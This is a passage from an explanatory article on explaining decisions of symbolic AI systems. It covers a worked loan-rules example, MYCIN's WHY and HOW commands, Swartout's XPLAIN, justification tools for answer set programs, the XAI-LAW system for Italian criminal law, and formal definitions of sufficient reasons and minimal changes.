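# Explaining the decisions of AI systems from the logical structure of a model

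## What it means to explain a decision from a symbolic model

A symbolic model is a computer program whose decisions follow from explicit statements, such as if-then rules, decision trees, plans or logical formulas. Because people can read those statements, a developer can build the explanation of a decision from the model itself. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) traces research on such explanations back more than four decades. The research developed around expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. One of these systems, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections in the 1970s. The research is now a branch of explainable AI, the study of how to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions.

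Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, describe symbolic AI as methods that represent knowledge of the world in a logical or related formal language and find solutions by search and reasoning. A neural network instead consists of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which it uses to multiply, add and transform its input through successive layers to produce a score. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. No weight can be read as a reason such as "this applicant has no steady job". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design the training procedure but still do not know what the network has learned from it.

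Rules written by an expert and a decision tree that a learning algorithm derives from past cases are both symbolic, because a reader can inspect each step from the case to the decision. But inspecting the steps may not tell the reader much. Čyras and colleagues argue that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they are symbolic. In answer set programming, one of their examples, a developer writes logical rules, possibly with exceptions, and a solver computes the solutions. Even when each rule is easy to read, how the solver got from the rules to a particular solution can still be hard to explain.

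### Ana's loan

Suppose a bank decides on loans with four rules. Its program reads them from the top and stops at the first one that applies.

1. If the applicant has defaulted on a past loan, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a high income, grant.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job and low debt, grant.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Ana has never defaulted, her income and debt are low, and she has no steady job. The program tests rule 1, finds no default and moves on. Rule 2 does not apply because her income is low. Rule 3 has two conditions, and Ana meets the one about debt but not the one about the job, so it does not apply either. Rule 4 has no condition of its own and applies to everyone who reaches it, so the bank refuses the loan.

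A rule trace records which rules a program applied, and in what order, to reach a conclusion. Ana's trace has one line: "Rule 4 applied: refuse." This is accurate but nearly uninformative, because the "otherwise" in rule 4 means that the three rules above it failed, and the trace leaves those failures out. A fuller trace would also list the failed tests: no past default, no high income, no steady job. Ana could work out what happened from that list, but she would first have to set aside her clean record, which did nothing to bring about the refusal.

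With four rules she can do the sorting in her head. Real rule bases are longer, and their traces contain clutter. Saribatur and colleagues describe a planning program that may move only coloured blocks, in a world where every block is coloured. The colour appears in the trace even though it doesn't distinguish one block from another. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in expert systems, Southwick (1991) adds that programmers write many rules purely for book-keeping or efficiency, and these appear in the trace alongside the rules that carry knowledge of the subject.

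### Four questions about one refusal

Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" wants to know which facts produced the outcome. For Ana, these are her low income and her lack of a steady job. The bank would refuse any applicant with both, whatever their debts or history, so together the two facts are what logicians call a sufficient reason.

Often, though, the person asking has an alternative in mind. "Why did the bank refuse me instead of granting the loan under rule 3, when my debt is so low?" The alternative is called the foil, and the answer depends on it. Ana did not get a loan under rule 3 because she lacks a steady job, and she did not get one under rule 2 because she lacks a high income. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with practitioners, who found that users mostly ask why after a surprise, and that the question then tends to imply "why not what I expected?" In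 *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 89.9% of the questions that users asked about a computed plan were contrastive why-questions. That figure depends somewhat on how the questions were counted, since the foil was most often just the absence of something in the plan, and almost any "why did you do this?" fits that description.

To answer "What if I found a steady job?", the program must run again on a changed case. Rule 3 would now apply and the bank would grant the loan. If Ana paid off more of her debt but stayed without a job, nothing would change. If she found the job but borrowed heavily for a car, the bank would refuse her again. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates this kind of question from "how to be that", which people ask when they want a different outcome and do not know which facts to alter. To answer a "how to be that" question,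 the program has to search for a smallest set of changes that could produce the outcome. The formal literature studies this under the heading of contrastive explanations, and it is also called minimal change.

The four rules don't include the reasons behind them. The bank may care about a steady job because it found that people with irregular earnings miss more payments, or somebody may have copied the rule from another lender. The reason for the order of the rules is also missing, even though swapping rules 1 and 2 would give the loan to a high earner with a past default.

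Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, drew attention to this gap with a rule from MYCIN: if the patient is less than 8 years old, do not prescribe tetracycline. The drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The rule includes neither fact, and the program could give good advice without them. Clancey also noticed that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively, which suggests that a developer cannot always fill the gap by asking the expert. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, revised his earlier view that such justifications objectively document why a rule is correct. He now called them design rationales written after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

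Researchers group these questions differently. Čyras and colleagues put "why not" and "what if" in one class, while *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, puts "what if" under "how" questions. For Ana's purposes, the useful difference is where the answer comes from. She can answer "why" from a record of the run, once somebody has picked out the facts that mattered. "Why not" also requires a foil, and "what if" requires a new run. Running the program cannot justify the rule itself.

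### True, understood, useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model decides. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argues that an explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because her credit history is too short. She finds this plausible and spends two years building a longer one. But the rules don't use the length of a credit history, so the bank refuses her again when she reapplies.

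A letter explaining a loan decision can still be false when it is based on a symbolic model. A person or program has to turn the model's rule into ordinary sentences, and the letter will be false if "a steady job and low debt" becomes "a steady job or low debt". Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation of a neural network is faithful, since anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An auditor who has the loan rules is much better placed to judge, because they can check the letter against the rules.

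An explanation can be faithful even when the rule it reports is foolish or unfair. Faithfulness also covers only the symbolic part of a system. If the bank adds a neural network that reads bank statements and outputs "steady job" or "no steady job", the trace through rules 1 to 4 remains faithful to the rules but doesn't explain how the network produced its output. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make this point about mixed systems in general in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, and discuss a more serious case. A driving system must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Because both lead to the same decision, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. The car stops correctly, but an explanation drawn from the rules would cite a red light when a person was crossing. The confusion becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network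 in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

Whether the person understands is a separate question. One way to measure understanding is to test whether people can apply what they have read to a new case. Saribatur and colleagues showed participants plants that a small answer set program had classified, with an explanation for each, and then had them classify new plants without any explanation. They measured understanding by the share of correct answers and effort by the answer time. They asked about confidence separately, which is sensible because someone can feel sure they have understood and still get the next case wrong.

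Finally, an explanation may or may not improve what the person does next. Southwick proposes a demanding standard, under which an explanation fails if it leaves people content with the conclusion but unable to act on it or refute it. "Rule 4 applied" is faithful, and Ana can understand it if she has the list, but she can't tell from it whether to look for a job, pay off debt or complain about an error in her file.

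An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon prefer the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system decided.

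### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Ana receives a decision, but many systems only advise. A loan officer, for example, might see the output of the four rules and then decide for herself. Researchers usually measure her trust, meaning her attitude to the program, with a questionnaire. They measure her reliance, meaning what she does with the program's advice, by recording whether she accepts or rejects it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. An officer who distrusts the program may still follow its advice because her manager expects her to.

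Neither quantity is good in itself. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this "appropriate reliance" in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Suppose the advice is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the officer accepts all of it. Her decisions are 80% accurate, possibly better than she would have done alone, and she may well give the program a high trust rating, but she has also accepted all 20 mistakes. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people can rely on a system appropriately.

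Agreement is also hard to interpret because the officer might have made the right decision anyway, in which case accepting right advice doesn't show that she can tell good advice from bad. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore have her decide before she sees the program's advice, then let her revise her decision. In the cases where she and the program initially disagree, the researchers count how often she switches from a wrong decision to right advice and how often she keeps a right decision despite wrong advice.

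Calibrated trust sounds similar but is a different concept. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) collects definitions of it, which mostly amount to a match between how well a person thinks a system performs and how well it actually performs. An officer who correctly believes that the program is right four times in five has calibrated trust, but she may still not know which fifth of its advice to reject.

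All of this assumes that somebody knows which advice was right. For a loan, that means knowing whether the applicant would have repaid, which a bank never learns about the people it turns away. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes that for personal and moral advice there may be no single correct answer.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proof is a very strong way to establish that an explanation is faithful, but it establishes nothing else. The definitions in *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only a sample. The loan rules use four yes-or-no facts, so there are sixteen possible kinds of applicant. Four of them have a low income and no steady job, and the rules refuse all four. This proves that Ana's two facts were enough for a refusal, but not that she can understand the explanation.

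A working system shows that a program can produce the explanation from rules that somebody actually uses. Simulations let researchers test how the size of the rule base or a listener's knowledge affects the explanation, though the simulated listener behaves as the researchers have assumed. Computer measurements matter most when nobody can read the model. A common method is to fit a simple, readable model to a complex one and count how often their outputs match. Even if they match often, the two models may reach those outputs for different reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that rules extracted from a network often approximate its decision boundaries rather than describe the computation it performs.

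Only studies of people can show how an explanation affects understanding and reliance. A controlled experiment gives some participants one explanation and others a different one or none, so that researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the explanation. It cannot establish that the explanation is faithful, as the system with the highlighted punctuation shows. Reviews that pool experiments reduce the risk of being misled by a fluke in any one of them, but any weaknesses the experiments share remain. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis collected, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Surveys and interviews record what people want to ask and how they feel about the answers, so they are better evidence on trust than on reliance. Observing systems in daily use shows what officers and applicants do when real money is at stake, but there is usually no comparison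 group to separate the effect of the explanation from other influences in the office.

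## Working systems: explanations read from the rules a program used

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who was building the program at Stanford, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule MYCIN was working on, written in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project, the team realised at its weekly meetings that a doctor could use the same display if it were in English. When the first journal article about MYCIN came out in 1973, that display was still the only explanation the program gave. Over the next two years Randall Davis replaced RULE with the command WHY, added a second command, HOW, and made the program keep a record of each consultation for both commands to use.

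### How MYCIN recorded its reasoning

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism growing in a patient's blood. It looks up the rules whose conclusions would identify the organism and tests their conditions. A condition may depend on a fact the program doesn't have yet, such as the category of bacteria the organism belongs to. Finding the category then becomes a new goal with its own rules, and the conditions of those rules may create further goals. When the program has no rule for a goal, it asks the doctor. This procedure is called backward chaining. The purpose of a question often isn't obvious to the doctor, because it lies several steps up the chain.

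As it runs, the program builds what Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call a history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists any question the program put to the doctor and the rules it tried, noting which succeeded and why the others failed. If testing a rule creates a new goal, that goal goes below the node that contains the rule. In their example, the top goal is the identity of "organism 1", for which rule 009 failed and rule 003 succeeded. Below it is the organism's category, for which rule 037 succeeded, and below that is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

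The program also needs a way to print a rule in English. MYCIN's developers wrote all the rules with a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function a sentence template with blanks. MYCIN translates a LISP expression that compares the organism's gram stain with the value "gramneg" as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg." Each conclusion has a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe it if all the conditions definitely hold, and MYCIN prints 0.8 as "strongly suggestive evidence". Because the templates belong to the functions, someone who adds a rule built from the same functions doesn't have to write an explanation for it.

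### WHY and HOW in one consultation

The dialogue that Scott and colleagues published starts at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. It could mean several things, so the program first prints its interpretation: why is it important to determine whether the patient caught the infection in hospital? It then goes one step up the history tree, from the hospital question to the organism's category, and prints rule 037, which links the two.

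MYCIN sorts the rule's conditions into those it has already established and those still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It has not yet established whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the patient did not, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

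The doctor types WHY again, and the program goes up another step. The category matters because rule 003 uses it to help identify the organism. MYCIN has already established that the blood sample came from a sterile source. If the organism and at least one member of the category have the same need for air, rule 003 gives evidence of strength 0.9 for each matching member.

HOW goes down the tree instead. Every condition on the screen has a number, and the doctor types HOW 1.3 to find out how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The answer is that rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so", with a reference to question 11. A doctor who disagrees with a conclusion can therefore trace it down to the particular rule or typed-in answer they disagree with.

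After the consultation, the doctor can type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN matches each question against about 50 sentence patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words, then passes it to a routine for that type of question. In one example, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The routine looks for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus, finds only rule 033, and checks what blocked it. Rule 033 requires a spherical organism, and MYCIN had already established that this condition was false, so it never tried the rule. The user then asks why the organism isn't spherical, and learns that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape. Ana needed this fuller kind of trace from the bank, listing each failed rule with the condition that blocked it.

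The rules in these answers are the same ones that MYCIN executes, so editing a rule changes both the program's behaviour and its explanation. But the explanation routines also depend on facts about how MYCIN selects and tries its rules, which programmers wrote into the routines by hand. If somebody later changed how the program selects rules without updating the routines, the explanations would be wrong.

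The team also collected bad answers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces some of them to MYCIN's failure to keep track of the dialogue, which forced users to spell out every question in full without referring to earlier exchanges. Others came from simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user knew and what the conversation had already covered.

### What the rules left out

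William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanation facility, tried to use it for teaching. His tutoring program, GUIDON, taught medical students from MYCIN's rules, and he was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help them. A doctor who consults MYCIN wants help with one patient, but a student has to learn to handle later patients alone. The student therefore needs to know why MYCIN asks its questions in a certain order and why its rules are true, and the rules did not contain this information.

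MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which the team entered them. If a student asks why alcoholism comes up before steroids, the only true answer is that the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543, whereas a physician who asked in that order might have had a reason for it.

In other places the order does make medical sense, but the rules don't state the reasons for it. Rule 535 checks that the infection is meningitis, that the meningitis is bacterial and that the patient is over 17 before it considers the patient's drinking. The checks on the infection narrow the diagnosis from the general to the specific, as a physician would. The age check keeps MYCIN from asking the doctor about a child's drinking. Neither kind of check is evidence about which bacterium is responsible. But a student cannot tell which conditions are evidence,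 because WHY sorts them only by whether MYCIN has established them.

The medical causes are missing too, as in the tetracycline rule. Under rule 543, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, the doctor should suspect *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas*. Steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection, but a student who types WHY gets the rule without this reason. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. For one dangerous infection, MYCIN recommends the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug, but the rule leaves out the fact that the two work better together.

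Someone who knows the reason for a rule can judge when to break it. The rule against giving tetracycline to young children protects their teeth from discolouration. If the infection might kill the child, a physician may decide to accept discoloured teeth and prescribe the drug, but MYCIN has no basis for making that exception.

Clancey wrote a small program to supply some of the causes behind MYCIN's rules. It restated each of the 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as part of a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule on alcoholism, the program explained that drinking allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and also lowers the patient's resistance.

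Clancey considered rewriting the rules around these causes but thought it would make diagnosis worse. Many of the causal steps cannot be observed in a patient and have to be assumed. Experienced physicians mostly go from findings to diagnosis by association, and use the causal explanation afterwards to check that everything fits. A program that explains well therefore needs knowledge that it would hardly use to make a diagnosis.

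His next system, NEOMYCIN, kept the two apart. It applied general strategies, such as considering unusual causes, to a separate body of medical rules. Clancey's team needed many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules to work out what each condition was for. In 1993, Clancey still thought the separation was right, but he had noticed that when a developer spells out exactly when a strategy applies, the program has to gather more information before using it and may fail to use it where it would have helped.

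Clancey based his criticism on building the tutor and analyzing the rules, not on comparing students' results. By 1993 he had thought of a different way to teach with MYCIN. He would have given students the program unchanged and challenged them to find patients it got wrong and explain why.

### Keeping the reasons while writing the program

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) looked for a way to prevent the reasons from getting lost. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommends doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the patient takes too much. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which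 can make people more sensitive to the drug, an answer the program could not have given.

The program could explain its decisions only by translating its own code into English. When a patient had myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor had to guess from this that the dose was going down. The lists were book-keeping, and the code didn't include the medical reason because the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

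A programmer could write the explanations in advance, a method known as canned text. But then somebody has to foresee every question and remember to revise the text whenever the code changes.

Swartout's system, XPLAIN, instead writes the advisory program and records how it did so. It starts with two bodies of knowledge. One, the domain model, is a network of medical causes. In this network, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat.

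The other body of knowledge consists of domain principles, which are general methods for achieving a goal. The principle for anticipating drug toxicity has a goal, a pattern and a method. The pattern is that some finding in the patient causes a dangerous effect that the drug can also cause. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding, and otherwise to leave the dose unchanged.

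XPLAIN begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it down into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle for that goal and compares its pattern with the domain model. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so for each one XPLAIN creates an instruction to check for it and reduce the dose if it is present. It refines these instructions until they are operations the computer can carry out directly. Each goal stays linked to the one it came from, so the finished program comes with a tree of the decisions behind it.

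If the advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the system looks up the goal and the principle that produced this step. It prints the goal, then the pattern with the medical facts filled in, then the method. The doctor reads that the system is anticipating toxicity, that low potassium increases automaticity and may lead to fibrillation, that digitalis also increases automaticity, and that the system will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor asks the same about calcium, the system gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium. Labels on the steps let the system leave book-keeping out of its explanations.

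The reasons and the code now come from the same source, so changing one cannot leave the other out of date, as it can with canned text. Swartout also changed the list of risk factors. The old advisor had treated thyroid function and advanced age as increasing a patient's sensitivity to digitalis, but he decided that they mostly slow the body's removal of the drug.

But people must still supply the domain model and the principles, and XPLAIN cannot justify those any more than MYCIN could justify its rules. If an arrow in the model is wrong, XPLAIN will write a faulty program and explain it just as fluently. Swartout also left aside questions about what the program's words mean, which an account of its reasons does not settle. For example, one tester was unsure whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable".

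Swartout continued the approach in a later project, Explainable Expert Systems. By 1993 Clancey had come to think that his own work had also missed how two people work out an explanation together, and he cited Moore and Swartout (1989) on that subject.

### Justifications in answer set programs

MYCIN tests one rule after another, so a record of its steps makes some sense as an explanation. An answer set program has no such sequence. Its solver searches for a solution, and a user would learn very little from the order of its guesses. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of the field, describes tools that mostly start from the finished solution and reconstruct the support for it as a justification, a tree or graph that shows which facts and rules support a conclusion.

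Their running example is a program for the manager of the Bremen Town Musicians, who owns a donkey aged 25. The program has three rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
(1) sold(D)     :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D)
(2) musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D)
(3) old(D)      :- donkey(D), age(D, A), A > 10
```

The word "not" stands for default negation. "Not musician" holds when the program cannot derive that the donkey is a musician, even without a proof that it isn't one.

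A solver recognises a solution by testing a candidate, such as the one in which the donkey is old and sold. It first deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts. This removes rule 2, which requires the donkey not to be sold. It then deletes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, which turns rule 1 into "an old donkey is sold". The candidate is a solution, or answer set, if the facts and the remaining rules produce everything in the candidate and nothing else, as they do here. The candidate in which the donkey becomes a musician and stays unsold also passes, so the program has two answer sets.

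Suppose the solver returns the one in which the donkey is sold, and the manager asks why.

For each statement in the answer set, the tool xclingo picks a rule that has the statement as its conclusion and whose conditions all hold. It then draws arrows to the statement from the rule's positive conditions (those without a "not"). The resulting graph counts as an explanation if its arrows never form a circle. For the sale, xclingo draws arrows from "donkey" and "old". Programmers can also attach a sentence to a rule for the tool to print, which is convenient but brings back the risk that Swartout saw in canned text.

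xASP2 begins with an approximation called the well-founded model, which identifies statements that are true in every answer set or false in every answer set and leaves the rest undecided. Here it establishes that the donkey is old but cannot decide between "sold" and "musician". xASP2 then looks for a minimal set of undecided statements that it has to assume false in order to derive the answer set, and finds "musician". Finally it draws a graph from the sale down to its leaves. Two of the leaves are facts, that this is a donkey and that it is 25 years old, and another is the assumption that it is not a musician.

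A third tool, s(CASP), starts from the question and works backwards, much like MYCIN. It prints that the donkey is sold because it is old and because there is no evidence that it is a musician. It also prints that there is no such evidence because the tool assumes that the donkey is sold.

That is circular because the rules are circular. Rules 1 and 2 allow the manager to sell the donkey or keep it as a musician, and they favour neither. A careful reader can discover this from the text in s(CASP) and from the leaf marked as an assumption in xASP2, but the xclingo graph leaves it out. Everything in that graph is true, but someone who saw only the graph could easily conclude that the donkey was sold because it was old, when the same rules would also have allowed the manager to keep an equally old donkey.

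The tools also differ in which programs they can handle. A choice rule lets the solver pick among several listed conclusions, an aggregate counts or adds things up, and a disjunction has "or" in its conclusion. Eiter and colleagues compare the three tools as follows.

| Tool | What it displays about "not musician" | Explains absent conclusions | Choice rules | Aggregates | Disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
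| xclingo | Nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xASP2 | An assumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| s(CASP) | No evidence for it, with a reason | Yes | No | No | No |

A manager might also ask why the donkey was sold rather than kept as a musician. Under the three rules above, there is no good answer because either was possible. Suppose a fourth rule bans musicians over 21, which leaves the sale as the only solution. An earlier method by Eiter and others looks for a program as similar as possible to the original in which the donkey becomes a musician. The resulting explanation is that rules 1 and 3 account for the sale, and that without the age limit, rule 2 could have made the donkey a musician.

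In this example, the method keeps the facts fixed and changes the rules. Its answer would suit an auditor reviewing the bank's policy. It would be of little use to Ana, since she can look for a job but cannot delete the bank's rule about jobs.

### Questions that the tools answer badly

Eiter and colleagues found that many more methods had been described than implemented in working software, and that several questions had no dedicated method. One such question is why a solution is the best. Suppose a hospital uses an answer set program to draw up a nurses' rota, with a penalty for every run of night shifts. If a nurse asks why there is no better rota, the developer can require the penalty to be lower than the current rota's and then ask why the program has no solution.

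Explaining why something is impossible is also hard. Debugging tools can find a small set of rules that cannot all hold together. An engineer can work with such a set, but Eiter and colleagues consider it unclear how to present one to anybody else. They mention one success, in product configuration, where a conflict between rules translates easily into a conflict between parts. In other cases, a person would see the reason at once if it were pointed out. For example, four regions that all border one another cannot be coloured with three colours so that neighbours differ. Nobody yet knows how to make a program find and present that kind of reason on its own.

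The tools do even worse with questions about several solutions at once. The nurse may notice that she works on Christmas Day in all ten rotas the program offers. A tool can explain each rota separately, but it cannot explain why she works that day in all of them. No tool can explain why a program has so many or so few solutions, either.

Results are also harder to explain when the problem is large. Most tools have to redo some of the solver's reasoning, which takes time, and the explanation may contain more rules than anyone wants to follow. Saribatur and colleagues work on this by leaving out or grouping details.

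### The Italian Criminal Code as a program

*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to criminal trials. It translates articles of the Italian Criminal Code into an answer set program that proposes decisions for a case, and uses xASP, a tool from the same family as xASP2, to explain each proposal. The system is meant to support judges and other legal experts, who would still make the decision.

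One of their rules defines snatch theft. A thief commits it by stealing an object and using violence on the object but not on a person, as when tearing a handbag from someone's shoulder. If there is violence against a person, the offence becomes robbery. The rule expresses this exception by default negation, written "not person_violence".

Suppose a thief tears away a handbag and the case file contains nothing about harm to its owner. The program concludes that this was snatch theft, and its explanation cites the theft, the violence against the bag and the absence of violence against the owner. It is important to include that absence because the lawyers may well argue over it. They should also notice that the program assumes the owner was unharmed only because the file doesn't record any harm. In this case the assumption favours the accused, since robbery is the more serious offence.

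The program handles some vague legal terms with choice rules. Whether a snatching counts as robbery can depend on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, which no article of the code defines in measurable terms. Dovier and colleagues define several levels of adherence and let the solver choose among them. Each level gives its own answer set, so the judge sees a range of possible outcomes. If a photograph shows a gap between the bag and the victim's waist, the user adds a constraint that excludes some of the levels. The justification can show what follows from each remaining level, but not why a judge should prefer one.

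The system also uses the program ILASP to learn rules from earlier verdicts. In Italy, past judgments can guide a judge but do not become part of the code. Dovier and colleagues therefore mark every learned rule, so users can tell whether a proposal follows from the articles alone or also draws on what other judges decided.

They wrote the rules for the articles by hand, after discussions with legal experts. They had also tried using ChatGPT to write a rule for an object adhering to the victim's body, but it produced one about the thief gaining control of the object, a different matter. xASP would have justified a decision from that rule as faithfully as from a correct one, so a lawyer still has to check the rules against the law.

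Dovier and colleagues decided against s(CASP), which other researchers have used for legal reasoning. Because s(CASP) starts from a single question and checks only the parts of the program relevant to it, it can return an answer even when the program as a whole is contradictory and has no solution. In court, this would produce a justification that looks sound but rests on an inconsistent set of laws.

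### Attackers and defenders

When a conclusion depends on an exception, people often explain it by giving the case for it, the objection, and the reason the objection fails. Argument-based justifications, which Eiter and colleagues trace to the theory of abstract argumentation, have this form. An argument consists of a conclusion, the facts and rules that lead to it, and the "not" conditions assumed to hold. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is something assumed to be false in the other.

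Suppose the program in the handbag example has two more rules. Under the first, a bruise on the victim counts as violence against her unless she already had the injury. Under the second, a hospital record of the injury from before the theft shows that she already had it. The file reports a bruise and includes such a record.

The argument for snatch theft starts from the theft and the violence against the bag, and assumes that there was no violence against the owner. A second argument attacks that assumption by concluding from her bruise that there was violence against her, but it assumes that the injury was not old. A third argument uses the hospital record to conclude that the injury was old, which defeats the second. No argument can attack the third, because it rests on a recorded fact and assumes nothing, so the charge of snatch theft stands. Without the hospital record, the second argument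 would be undefeated and the charge would become robbery.

In this program, the well-founded model already establishes that there was no violence against the owner, so a graph of the kind xASP2 draws can stop at that statement without showing the bruise or the record. A prosecutor who has seen the bruise would find that graph unsatisfying. The argument-based version includes both her objection and the answer to it.

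In this form, the argument for selling the donkey assumes that it is not a musician, and the argument for keeping it as a musician assumes that it is not sold. Each argument attacks the other and defends itself by doing so. A reader can see that the rules give no reason to prefer either one.

The software is less advanced than the idea. In the survey by Eiter and colleagues, the tool for argument-based justifications is LABAS. It cannot handle choice rules, so it could not explain the part of XAI-LAW that deals with vague terms.

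### What the builders tested

These systems show that a program can generate an explanation from the rules behind its decision, but their builders did much less to find out whether the explanations helped anyone. MYCIN's developers write that the need for explanation seemed "immediately intuitive". A later survey of 200 physicians supported this view, but it recorded opinions about such systems rather than results. Swartout learned what people ask from trials with medical students, but he answered the questions himself. Dovier and colleagues checked their program against past verdicts, which tests its conclusions but not whether a judge understands them. Clancey came closest to using the explanations in practice, and he found that students needed something else.

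## Theory: which facts are enough for a decision, and which changes would alter it

Ana's full trace lists her clean record along with the two facts that caused the refusal. To separate those two facts from her record, a program needs an exact test of whether a given set of facts is enough for a decision. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, traces the standard test to two proposals, from 2018 and 2019, that turned out to be equivalent. His own group made the second proposal and has produced much of the theory since.

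### Facts that are enough

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of several classes. The bank's rules are a classifier with the classes "grant" and "refuse". The definition needs a few symbols:

- *U* is the set of all cases that the features allow. For the bank's four features (default, income, job and debt), these are the sixteen kinds of applicant.
- *v* is the case to explain, and *x* is any case in *U*. Their values for feature *i* are vᵢ and xᵢ.
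- κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the function that gives each case its class, so κ(v) is the decision to explain.
- *S* is a set of features.

The set *S* is sufficient if the following holds:

```
for every x in U:  if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)
```

In other words, everyone who shares the applicant's values for the features in *S* gets the same decision, whatever their other values. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that would lose this guarantee if any one feature were removed.

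Any set of facts that guarantees Ana's refusal must include her income, because she would get the loan if her income were high and everything else stayed the same. It must also include her job, because she would get the loan if only that changed to a steady job. These two facts are already known to be enough, so Ana has exactly one sufficient reason, {income, job}. Her low debt and lack of a past default are irrelevant to the refusal because they belong to no sufficient reason, even though the lack of a default appears in her trace.

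The guarantee covers other people as well as Ana, so it is easy to check. If an auditor finds one applicant with a low income and no steady job who got a loan, the explanation is false.

### Changes that could alter the decision

A minimal change answers the opposite question. Let *C* be a set of features that may take new values while all the others stay as they are. *C* can alter the decision if the following holds:

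```
for some x in U:  xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in C, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)
```

*C* is a minimal change if no smaller set inside it would do. Ana has two minimal changes, {income} and {job}.

Her low debt and clean record are in neither set, so they are irrelevant to the refusal. If she found a steady job, though, an approval would depend on both.

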